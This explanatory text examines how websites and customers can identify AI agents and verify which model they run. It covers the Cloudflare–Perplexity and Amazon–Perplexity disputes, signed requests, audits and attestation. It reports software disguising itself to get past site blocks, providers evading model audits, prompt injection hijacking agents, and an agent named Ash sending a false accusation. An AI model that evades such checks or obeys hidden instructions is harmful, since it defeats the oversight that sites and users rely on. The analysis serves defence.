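Cloudflare bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and that had no public links to them. It put a robots.txt file on them that forbade all automated visits, and added firewall rules against Perplexity's declared crawlers. Then it asked Perplexity's service about the domains and got detailed answers about their contents.

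According to Cloudflare, Perplexity's software first used its declared user-agent string. After a site blocked it, Cloudflare said, requests arrived with a string for Chrome on a Mac. These came from several networks and from changing IP addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges. Cloudflare estimated that its customers' websites received 20 to 25 million requests a day with the declared string and 3 to 6 million with the Chrome string.

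Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT, whose software read the ban in robots.txt and stopped. When Cloudflare removed the ban but showed a block page, the software stopped again, and no unlabelled visitor took its place.

TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* reports Perplexity's claim that Cloudflare had confused it with BrowserBase, a service that runs browsers in the cloud for many customers. Perplexity said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase, at most 1.5% of the lower end of Cloudflare's estimate. It also argued that fetching a page because a user has just asked about it differs from crawling, in which software visits millions of pages to build a database.

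Perplexity could be right about the volume of traffic. Cloudflare identified the unlabelled traffic with machine learning and network signals that it did not publish, so outsiders can't check the attribution. But the reply doesn't explain how Perplexity could answer questions about the test domains. Hardly anyone outside Cloudflare knew of those domains, so Perplexity, or a service working for it, must have fetched the pages after the declared crawlers failed.

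The argument about users is a reasonable defence of ignoring robots.txt, since a person with an ordinary browser ignores it too, but a weaker defence of switching to Chrome's label after a site refuses access. Both companies had a commercial interest in the dispute. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking bots, and Perplexity called its accusation a publicity stunt.

Cloudflare could still detect the traffic despite its false label. It says that its systems scored all the falsely labelled requests as automated, and that none passed the challenges it uses to distinguish people from bots. It removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added a rule against the falsely labelled crawler. When a block worked, Perplexity's answers about the site became vaguer.

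### Amazon and the Comet browser

The requests in Cloudflare's test came from servers, whereas Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is about software on the customer's own computer. Comet, Perplexity's browser, has an AI assistant that can search a shop, fill a basket and pay. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and others joined in support of Perplexity, states that the browser and assistant run on the user's computer, AI models on Perplexity's servers determine the assistant's next step, and only the browser contacts Amazon.

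After the customer logs in, Amazon receives the account's cookie and Chrome's user-agent string from the customer's usual IP address, whether the customer or the assistant is clicking.

In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter to Perplexity's chief executive, Amazon's lawyer set out the company's complaints (Kaba, 2025). In November 2024, Perplexity had placed orders for its users through a few of its own Amazon accounts, and it agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon detected Comet's assistant in its shop and asked Perplexity to identify it. Perplexity refused, so Amazon blocked the assistant. The letter alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version of Comet that got past the block.

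Comet sends Chrome's user-agent string, and Perplexity declined to send one that would reveal the assistant. Legal summaries of the case often miss this distinction and state that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) notes that a string revealing the assistant would have let Amazon both identify and block it. Perplexity therefore had a strong reason not to send one.

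Amazon argues that software offering to buy things from other businesses should operate openly and accept a business's decision not to take part. It compares agents to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants. Amazon also argues in its letter that openness helps security, because attackers can hide instructions in a web page for an agent to follow, and a shop has more trouble managing that risk if it can't tell which sessions have an agent in them.

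Perplexity answered that "User agents are exactly that: agents of the user", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*. On this view, customers may choose the software they shop with. Educated Guesswork argues that if a shop's terms can oblige a browser to announce an AI assistant, they could also oblige it to announce an ad blocker, and the shop could then refuse everyone who uses one. Amazon also has a commercial reason to want control, because an agent can skip the sponsored products that sellers pay Amazon to display.

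Amazon's security argument is the better of its two, but a label would help only partly. Amazon could learn from it that an agent was present, and perhaps which product it was, but not whether someone had taken control of the agent through a hidden instruction.

### What the courts decided

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 the district court granted a preliminary injunction, which would have barred the assistant from Amazon's shop until the case was decided. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court thought Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission even where customers had given theirs. The injunction never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on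 Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March that the Ninth Circuit appeals court had suspended it during Perplexity's appeal.

The Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction on 4 August. The CFAA punishes whoever intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the court found that the customer accesses Amazon's site with the help of the assistant, which is "a tool, not a person". Perplexity may receive screenshots and send instructions, but that alone doesn't amount to access. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) adds that the judges worried Amazon's reading of the law could make customers criminally liable. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak.

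Amazon's lawyer argued that the shopping would stop if someone cut the connection to Perplexity, so the customer couldn't be the only one accessing the site. Educated Guesswork answers that Perplexity could run a smaller model on the customer's computer, and Amazon would object about as much. It also points out that a browser's maker could send commands that no user had asked for. A request from a customer's computer is therefore weak evidence that the customer is in control.

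The ruling does not settle whether an agent has to identify itself. The court said it was not creating a "new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*), and a footnote in the ruling leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. In a comment on the same page as McCarthy's article, law professor Eric Goldman says he expects courts to look closely at what each agent's maker does, because a maker that does enough could become legally responsible for the access.

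On 18 August, Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, according to FindLaw. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in this complaint Amazon relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The case had not reached a final judgment at that point.

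Amazon's argument fits a contract claim better than a hacking claim, because Amazon's terms explicitly require agents to identify themselves. But the customer is the one who agreed to those terms, and an ordinary customer doesn't know what user-agent string a browser sends.

The day before the new complaint, Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse, and said at the launch that the agent can use a stored password without seeing it. Amazon detected Muse even though it carried no label, as it had detected Comet a year earlier.

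### Signing each request

Operators who want websites to recognise their agents now have a better option than a user-agent string. Meunier (2025) announced two drafts for Web Bot Auth, a system in which the agent signs its web requests. The system builds on HTTP Message Signatures, an existing standard for signing chosen parts of a web message. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current protocol.

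Suppose the flight agent of Harbour Travel, the invented company from earlier examples, wants to read fares on an airline's website.

1. Harbour generates a key pair. It publishes the public key in a directory at a fixed location on its own domain and gives the agent the private key.
2. The agent chooses which parts of the request to sign, adds the time and an expiry time, and signs them all with the private key.
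3. The airline's server reads Harbour's domain from the request and downloads the directory over an encrypted connection, unless it already has a copy.
4. The server rebuilds the signed text from the request it received. It checks the signature with the public key and confirms that the expiry time has not passed.
5. The server decides what Harbour's agents may do on the site.

A simplified request might look like this, with the long codes shortened.

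| Part of the request | What it means |
|---|---|
| `GET /fares?to=oslo` | The page the agent wants |
| `Host: airline.example` | The website it is asking |
| `User-Agent: HarbourFlights/2.1` | The agent's ordinary label, which is unsigned here |
| `Signature-Agent: "https://harbourtravel.example"` | Where to find Harbour's public keys |
| `Signature-Input: ("@authority" "signature-agent")` | The signed parts, which are the airline's domain and the Signature-Agent line |
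| `created=1796126400; expires=1796126700` | Valid from 12:00 to 12:05 UTC on 1 December 2026, written as seconds since 1970 |
| `keyid="poqkLG..."` | Which of Harbour's keys to use |
| `tag="web-bot-auth"` | The purpose of the signature |
| `Signature: jdq0SqO...` | The signature itself |

The signature also covers the times, the key's ID and the tag. If a dishonest website received a request from Harbour's agent and forwarded it to the airline, the check would fail because the agent signed a different domain. The signature expires at 12:05, so an exact copy of a request would also fail after that.

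This request's signature doesn't cover the page address, so anyone who obtained it could, within those five minutes, attach it to a request for another page on the airline's site. Encryption hides the signature from eavesdroppers, but not from a company that relays the airline's traffic. The agent can prevent its reuse for other pages by signing the page address too. It can also include a single-use number so that the airline can reject a repeated request.

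Unlike a list of IP addresses, a signature still works when Harbour moves its agent to another cloud provider or shares an address with strangers. Like the signature on an agent card, it doesn't show whether Harbour deserves trust. It also doesn't show which customer wanted the fares or what that customer allowed, which delegation standards are meant to show.

The IETF has not finished the standard. In June 2026 the text was still a proposal from Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google. A version dated 1 September carries the name of the IETF's Web Bot Auth working group, which means the group has taken it up.

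In August 2025, Cloudflare reported that ChatGPT's agent was already signing its requests. A year later, Loosemore (2026) wrote in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers of public services and businesses, that some agents in the cloud sign their traffic. Neither source gives a count, so it is hard to judge how much of the web's agent traffic is signed.

### Agents that look like their users

Perplexity could have signed its Comet assistant's requests, but that would have made them easier for Amazon to block. Web Bot Auth makes it very hard to impersonate Harbour's agent, but it can't force operators to identify their agents. An agent that doesn't sign its requests looks like the many other visitors who have no signature.

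An office can give a certificate to each device it owns and block any device without one from its network. A public website can't require a signature from every visitor, because its human customers don't have one. It could demand proof that each visitor uses an approved browser, but Educated Guesswork objects that websites could then stop people from running software of their choice.

An agent is hardest to tell apart from its user when it works inside the user's own browser or phone. Educated Guesswork writes that if the agent uses the same cookies and stored data, then to the website "it's basically the user". Loosemore advises organisations to treat a valid login as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a person pressed the button.

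Websites can still look for unusual behaviour, such as clicks that come too fast, and Amazon's and Cloudflare's experience shows that this sometimes works. But a shop that correctly detects software still doesn't know whether the customer asked the software to buy anything, so it may turn away a disabled customer's software assistant along with a thief's program.

Signing will probably spread where it brings agents benefits, such as fewer challenges or a faster way to exchange information. If a website uses signatures mainly to block agents, operators have the same reason to avoid signing that Perplexity had to avoid an honest user-agent string.

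### Limiting the action, whoever asks

Loosemore therefore proposes two sets of controls. If an agent declares itself, the organisation should check who operates it and whether the user's permission covers the exact request. Before any action with serious consequences, the organisation should also apply its own limits, which should work even if it doesn't know an agent is involved. These include a spending cap, a new confirmation from the person, a receipt and a way to undo the result. Network administrators reason similarly when they confine a printer to a restricted segment in case a laptop has copied its address.

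Suppose Mina has an assistant in her browser and an account at an online shop. The shop lets any logged-in session reorder groceries for up to £100 to her usual address. One afternoon, an order comes from her session for a £900 laptop, to be delivered to an address she has never used. Mina may be buying a present, or the assistant may have followed an instruction hidden in a product review. The shop doesn't need to know which, because it holds the order and asks Mina to approve the item, price and address on her phone.

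The confirmation has to reach Mina by a route the assistant doesn't control. If the shop displays an "Are you sure?" button in the browser, the assistant can click it. If the assistant reads her email, it can also use a code sent there. Loosemore notes that some agents can already operate phone apps, so a tap on the phone may not be enough in future. A passkey would be harder for an agent to use alone, because a device typically releases this login key only after a fingerprint or PIN check.

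These controls also have drawbacks. Every customer who buys an expensive present has to confirm it, including those who have never used an agent. If the shop sets the cap too low, people will soon approve requests without reading them, as critics of constant consent prompts already fear. Some actions can't be undone, such as revealing a medical record.

Limits on actions also don't help much with an agent that only reads. No purchase or payment took place on Cloudflare's test domains, so there was nothing to confirm. A publisher that doesn't want an AI service to copy its articles still has to detect the visitor, put the articles behind a login or rely on the law.

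Harmless-looking requests can also cause problems in large numbers. Loosemore describes a Dutch municipality where objections to property valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service for filing them. People were behind those objections, and each one may have been legitimate. Capping objections or requiring confirmation of each one would not have given the municipality more staff to read them. Loosemore accepts that these controls won't deal with all of this pressure.

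### The person behind the agent

Even a reliable way to identify agents could do harm, because an agent's requests can reveal a lot about its user. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) gives the example of someone who needs a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A record of visits to airline websites would show that the person was planning to travel, but the agent's instructions would also reveal their medical condition, their budget and the interview they were hiding from their employer.

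If the agent presents the same identifier to the airline, a clinic and a recruitment site, those companies can combine their records. Phone makers introduced random MAC addresses to prevent this kind of tracking. Revealing that someone uses an agent can also be sensitive, since some people rely on one when a disability makes websites hard to navigate.

Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, argues for strong identification in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). He wants each agent to have a durable cryptographic identity and limits set by its user. He also wants every action to trace back to a real person, who can withdraw the agent's authority at any time. Otherwise, he argues, a shop or bank can't reliably tell a genuine purchase from one made by a hijacked agent. Flanagan agrees that perhaps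 the most compelling reason to identify an agent is to work out who is liable when something goes wrong.

The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because a website can often check an agent's authority without learning who gave it. An airline needs to know that the agent may spend £400 and that the payment is valid. It needs a passenger's name to issue the ticket, but not to display the fares. Web Bot Auth fits this approach if an operator uses one key for all its customers, because the signature then identifies the operator but not the customer. An agent that a developer runs for one person lacks this protection, because its key always points to that person.

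For disputes, the operator could give each transaction a new reference number and keep a private record of which customer it belongs to. A shop could trace a bad order by asking the operator, but two shops could not use the numbers to identify a shared customer. The operator would still have a record of everything the agent had done for each user. Amazon complained in its letter that Perplexity's terms allow it to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories. EFF replies in its brief that Comet keeps passwords on the user's device, but accepts that the assistant may send information about the page and relevant browsing history to Perplexity's servers.

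## Proving which model is running

A signed web request can show that Harbour Travel runs the agent that sent it, but not which AI model the agent uses. Harbour promises "a leading AI model" in its agent card, and A2A gives callers no way to check this. Harbour could save money by using a cheaper model. Harbour may not know which model it has, because many operators rent models from other companies and receive only text in return. This matters to a customer who chose the agent for its test results, because results for one model are weak evidence of how another will perform.

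### Asking the model

The simplest check is to ask "Which model are you?" A language model answers from patterns it learned in training and from the text it has just received, since it has no serial number to look up. Developers usually train a model to give its own name, but the training text may include answers from other companies' models. The operator can also supply a name in the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's message.

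In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) told three older models, released in 2024 by Google, Mistral and Alibaba, "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI." The models then identified themselves correctly much less often, although some answers still named the real developer. Without the false instruction, the models gave their family name and developer but no further detail. When asked about their size, or whether they were compressed copies, they answered correctly less than 5% of the time.

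Later models did better on the family name. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports 320 trials with four models that reason step by step before answering. The models gave the right family in 314 trials, a wrong or confused answer in four, and no answer in two. None gave its exact model name. A customer who pays for an expensive model and receives a cheaper one from the same family therefore could not detect the substitution by asking.

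Other recent models often name the wrong company. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models (26.8%) named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) tested 16 models with indirect questions. In one, a user needs the model's name to claim a work expense. In another, a museum visitor fifty years from now reads a sign about who developed the model. Each model had 90 or 120 conversations, in which another AI model asked up to three follow-up questions if the answer was vague.

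MiniMax-M2.5 made a direct false claim in 82% of conversations, the highest rate of any model tested, while GPT-5.4 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 were at or near zero. Some newer versions had much lower rates than their predecessors. The rate fell from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus, and from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for Kimi K2.6.

These rates come from questions designed to cause mistakes, so they don't predict how often a model would misname itself in ordinary use. An AI judge gave all the verdicts, and when Krishna and Jain checked some by hand, they found that it had not consistently separated direct from indirect claims. They suspect that some models learned false names through distillation, which means training on another model's outputs, but they acknowledge that their evidence is only a correlation. A model could also pick up a rival's name from chatbot conversations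 posted online.

A model can't work out its identity from its own writing style either. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models had to choose which of ten models had written a text, and their accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing.

A wrong name is weak evidence that a provider has switched models, because an honest provider of MiniMax-M2.5 would have failed a name check in most of Krishna and Jain's conversations. A dishonest provider could pass the check by adding one sentence to the system prompt.

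### Comparing a service with known models

Fingerprinting relies on how a model answers other questions. An auditor asks many known models the same questions and stores their answers, then asks the unknown service those questions and looks for the closest match.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used this method on unofficial resellers, which sell access to well-known models in places where the official service is expensive or unavailable. They found 17 such resellers in the code behind 187 research papers. In late 2025, they tested eight models from each of three resellers. Of these 24 models, 11 (45.83%) most closely matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the right model, but much less closely than the official service did.

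The team measured the method's errors on six services it set up itself, three honest and three with a hidden substitute. Fingerprinting gave the right verdict 96% of the time, flagging honest services in 3% of cases and missing substitutes in 5%. At a 3% error rate, 24 honest services would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so false alarms can hardly explain 11 failures. But the trial covered only three substitutions, and resellers may use others that are harder to detect.

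The substitute may also not be the model it matches most closely. At two resellers, the service sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Yet these services scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics exam. Zhang and colleagues would expect a much larger gap from a model of that size. They suggest that a substitute can score nearly as well as the original on standard tests. It seems at least as likely that the resellers were running a stronger model missing from the auditors' collection.

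A model can match its advertised name and still give customers a much worse service than they thought they were buying. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 83.82% on Google's service to about 37% on theirs. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers turned off most of the model's reasoning to save money.

### Catching a provider that switches only sometimes

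A provider can make substitution harder to detect by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. Cai and colleagues tried a statistical test from 2024 that compares a service's outputs with those of the real model. When a compressed copy wrote 20% of the outputs, the test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it would wrongly flag an honest provider.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look for individual responses that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. Their audit, published in October 2026, works as follows:

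1. The auditor sends 200 ordinary requests to the service and gets one response to each.
2. The auditor runs a separate copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising it would find each response. A word is more surprising if the model gave it a lower probability.
3. The software adjusts for temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. Honest providers use different temperatures, which shifts the scores of all 200 responses together.
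4. It counts the responses that are still unusual and compares the count with a limit based on honest settings.

The score for each response is:

score = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

A response with an actual surprise of 58, an expected surprise of 40 and a standard deviation of 5 has a score of 3.6. Scores above 3 count as unusual. For long responses from the model Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was five unusual responses out of 200, so six would flag the provider.

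Mei and colleagues tested the audit on 26 services that they classed as honest, and it wrongly flagged each one at most 6.9% of the time. They then mixed in responses from other models. When these made up 10% of the total, the audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. The table gives the results for Qwen3.8-27B.

| Model that wrote 10% of the responses | Detected, short responses | Detected, long responses |
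|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model in the same family | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model with a different design | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from its developer | 42% | 0% |

The audit is weakest against a close relative of the advertised model. In the last row, it detected at most 7% of substitutions in long responses, even when the old release generated a quarter of the responses. Doubling the requests to 400 didn't help there, though it raised detection in the row above from 69% to 93%. Both rows concern the same release, so how a provider runs a model can apparently determine whether the audit works.

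False alarms are also more likely outside the 26 ordinary services. When a provider openly added its own system prompt, the audit flagged it 79% of the time on short responses and 99% of the time on long ones. An auditor needs a copy of the advertised model, so this method can't check services whose models are secret, such as GPT or Claude.

Compressed copies are also hard to detect because they behave much like the original. Software that Cai and colleagues trained to tell the two apart was right about half the time, no better than guessing. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports better results with carefully chosen questions. One type of question exposed a compressed copy of a small Qwen model in 42% of responses. If the copy answered 10% of requests, each question would have a 4.2% chance of exposing it, and an auditor would need about 72 questions for a 95% chance of catching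 it at least once. Another type of question worked only 6% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate of about 5%.

All these tests become less reliable when a provider expects them. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider could recognise common audit questions and send only those to the real model. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, show that a provider can adapt a weaker model to pass fingerprint tests as a stronger one. Audits are still useful against a provider that cuts costs carelessly, and a careful one would have to spend some of its savings on avoiding detection.

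### Attestation, step by step

An auditor wouldn't have to guess which model was running from its answers if the machine could prove what software it had loaded. Some processors can run software in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. These processors can produce an attestation, a signed statement about the software in that area.

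Suppose Harbour runs an open model this way, and Mina's assistant wants to check it before booking her flight.

1. An auditor examines Harbour's software and publishes its hash, which becomes the expected value. The software contains a second hash, for the model's weights, and refuses to load any others. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training.
2. When the server starts, the processor calculates a hash of the software that it loads into the protected area. This is called the measurement.
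3. Mina's assistant sends a new random number.
4. The processor signs the measurement and the random number with a key that the manufacturer placed in the chip. It also signs a public key that belongs to the protected software.
5. The assistant checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, much as a network checks a device's factory certificate. It also checks the random number and compares the measurement with the expected value.
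6. If everything matches, the assistant sends its request over a connection that only the holder of the matching private key can open.

The random number prevents Harbour from reusing an old attestation. The connection in step 6 stops Harbour from getting an attestation from one server and answering from another. If somebody changes even one character of the software, the measurement changes and the check fails.

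Cai and colleagues measured how much protection slows an eight-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 requests at once, output fell from 971 to 943 tokens a second, or about 3%. With a single request, it fell from 117 to 99, or about 15%. A busy provider could probably accept the slowdown, but customers can't add attestation themselves, so they depend on the provider to offer it.

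The customer also has to trust the chip maker and whoever published the expected value. Anyone can calculate the hash of an open model's weights, but outsiders can't do this for a secret model. For a secret model, an attestation can show at most that the server loaded the same weights an auditor examined. That would still be enough to tell a customer that the auditor's test results apply.

### An agent whose host is dishonest

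In many agents, a small program on the host sends requests to a model that runs on another company's servers, and acts on the answers. Whoever controls the host could change an answer, or write one by hand and present it as the agent's decision. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites cases in which developers impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

The VET system gives an agent an identity document that lists its model, its tools and a way to verify the output of each. An agent card describes an agent but doesn't include these verification methods. The agent's identifier in VET is the hash of its identity document, so changing any entry produces a new identifier.

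VET accepts several kinds of proof. For secret models on a company's servers, Grigor and colleagues favour one that uses a notary, an outside service. The program and the notary must work together to set up the encrypted connection to the model company, but only the program can read what passes through it. The notary then signs a code that fixes the content of the conversation. The program can show a verifier the model's answer while hiding other parts, such as its API key. The verifier checks the notary's signature and checks that the program built the request as the identity document specifies.

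Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent that published such a proof with each decision. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average, which is fast enough for an agent that trades occasionally. Long conversations were slower, and by the 32nd message, responses took about two to eight times as long as they would have without a notary. A purely mathematical proof of the model's calculations needs neither a notary nor special hardware, but one took around 15 seconds per step for a network with only 61,000 parameters, and modern language models have billions.

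The notary's proof shows which company's server sent the answer, but VET assumes the server ran the model it was supposed to run. If the company secretly used a cheaper model, the proof would still be valid. A customer who suspects this would need an attestation from the company or one of the audits described above.

A dishonest host can also choose which genuine answers to publish. It could ask the trading agent ten times whether to buy a particular currency, receive nine answers against and one in favour, and publish only the one in favour, with a valid proof. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that a host could present an old proof as new. They propose timestamps to prevent reuse, but a timestamp wouldn't reveal the nine unpublished answers.

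### Putting the model's hash in the identifier

*Who is the 'I' in AI?*, a 2026 paper on decentralised identity, proposes recording an agent's decentralised identifier and a SHA-256 hash of its weights on a blockchain. Agents that use the same model release have the same hash, so the hash identifies the model, and the decentralised identifier distinguishes one agent from another.

The record shows which model the operator registered. Outsiders can't hash the running model, because the operator keeps the weights secret, so they can't use the recorded hash to check whether the operator has since switched models. The proposed system looks for changes in behaviour instead. In the paper's example, an agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. The system allows three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds, so it raises an alert at 280 milliseconds but not at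 230.

Response time is weak evidence, since a busy server can slow down the right model and an operator can add a delay to a faster substitute. The paper's proof that the system will detect a switch assumes that the switch changes some measured behaviour by more than the allowed amount, and the conclusion follows almost directly from that assumption. The paper acknowledges that a careful substitute could go undetected, and recommends measuring more kinds of behaviour and setting the limits statistically.

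Attestation would be more direct, because the protected software can compare the weights with the registered hash as it loads them. The paper leaves out trusted hardware so that its system can work on more machines. That is reasonable for a small developer with an ordinary server, but customers then have to judge from behaviour alone whether the registered model is the one running.

### When someone extracts the chip's key

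Attestation depends on the key in the chip staying secret. Physical attacks published in 2025 extracted attestation keys from some processors. Someone with an extracted key can sign a false measurement, so a server could appear to run the approved model in a protected area while running something else.

Chip makers replied that they had not designed these protections to withstand someone with physical access to the machine. That answer is fair for a company that rents a server in a well-guarded data centre and worries mainly about remote attackers. It is much less reassuring in the situation VET addresses, where the person who controls the machine may be the attacker.

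Defenders can reduce the risk without replacing the hardware. A verifier can accept attestations only from machines in data centres it trusts, and the chip maker can revoke a key once it learns that the key has been stolen. An operator that rents machines from an independent cloud company would need that company's help to reach the chip. But with these measures the customer relies on the data centre's staff as well as the chip.

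### A hijacked agent with valid credentials

An attacker doesn't need to steal the chip's key if hostile text can get the agent to misuse its own credentials. Suppose Harbour's agent reads a hotel page with a hidden instruction to send customers' passport numbers to a stranger, and the model obeys. The agent signs the message with its real key, and the attestation is also valid because the server still has the approved software and weights. Similarly, the agent Ash sent its false accusation from its own email account.

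Defenders of attestation can reply that it rules out some explanations for what happened, such as a different model or altered software, and was never meant to prove good behaviour. It can also cover ordinary code that limits what the model may do. If Harbour's attested software blocks any message that contains a passport number unless the recipient is an approved airline, the hidden instruction fails even though the model followed it. This safeguard works only if the model can't edit the code and someone has anticipated the harmful action.

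A delay may limit the damage from a problem nobody anticipated. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* suggests holding back large transactions so that the owner can cancel the agent's authority. In its example, trades above $10,000 wait for 64 blockchain updates, or about 13 minutes at 12 seconds each. A cancellation takes about 20 updates to become final, which leaves the owner almost nine minutes to notice the problem and act. That may be enough if an alert reaches the owner's phone, but not if the owner is asleep.

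VET could help investigators afterwards, because its record of an agent's work includes the tool results that the model received. An investigator with access to the full record could find the hotel page and its hidden instruction. But the operator may have kept that part private, and the stranger would already have the passport numbers by the time anyone investigated.

### When an agent is no longer the same agent

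An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, memory and tools, which can change while the weights stay the same. The table covers the case where the operator keeps the same private key and updates the agent's records honestly.

| Change | Private key | Hash of the weights | VET identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent moves to another server | Same | Same | Same |
| The operator switches to a different model | Same | New | New |
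| The operator adds a tool | Same | Same | New |
| The operator rewrites the agent's instructions | Same | Same | New only if the document covers them |
| The agent's memory changes | Same | Same | Same |
| Hostile text takes control of the agent | Same | Same | Same |

Which changes matter depends on why someone is checking. If Mina wants a refund, she needs to know that Harbour ran the agent, and it doesn't matter whether Harbour has changed the model since. If her employer approved the agent after a safety test, a new model or tool could make the test result out of date, even if the agent has the same name and key.

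Memory is the hardest part to deal with. When an impostor got Ash to rewrite its memory file, the model stayed the same, so a hash of its weights would not have changed. Including the memory in the identifier would have exposed the rewrite, but an agent's memory may change after every conversation. The identifier would then change just as often, and customers could no longer use it to recognise the agent.

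An operator could instead give the agent a permanent identifier and a separate version number that changes with the model, instructions or tools. The operator could also record memory changes in a signed log that the agent can't edit. Mina's employer could then require a new test for each version, and Harbour could restore an earlier memory after an attack. The operator would still have to decide which memory changes require a new test. A note about a customer's seat preference probably wouldn't, but a note naming a stranger as the agent's administrator certainly would.
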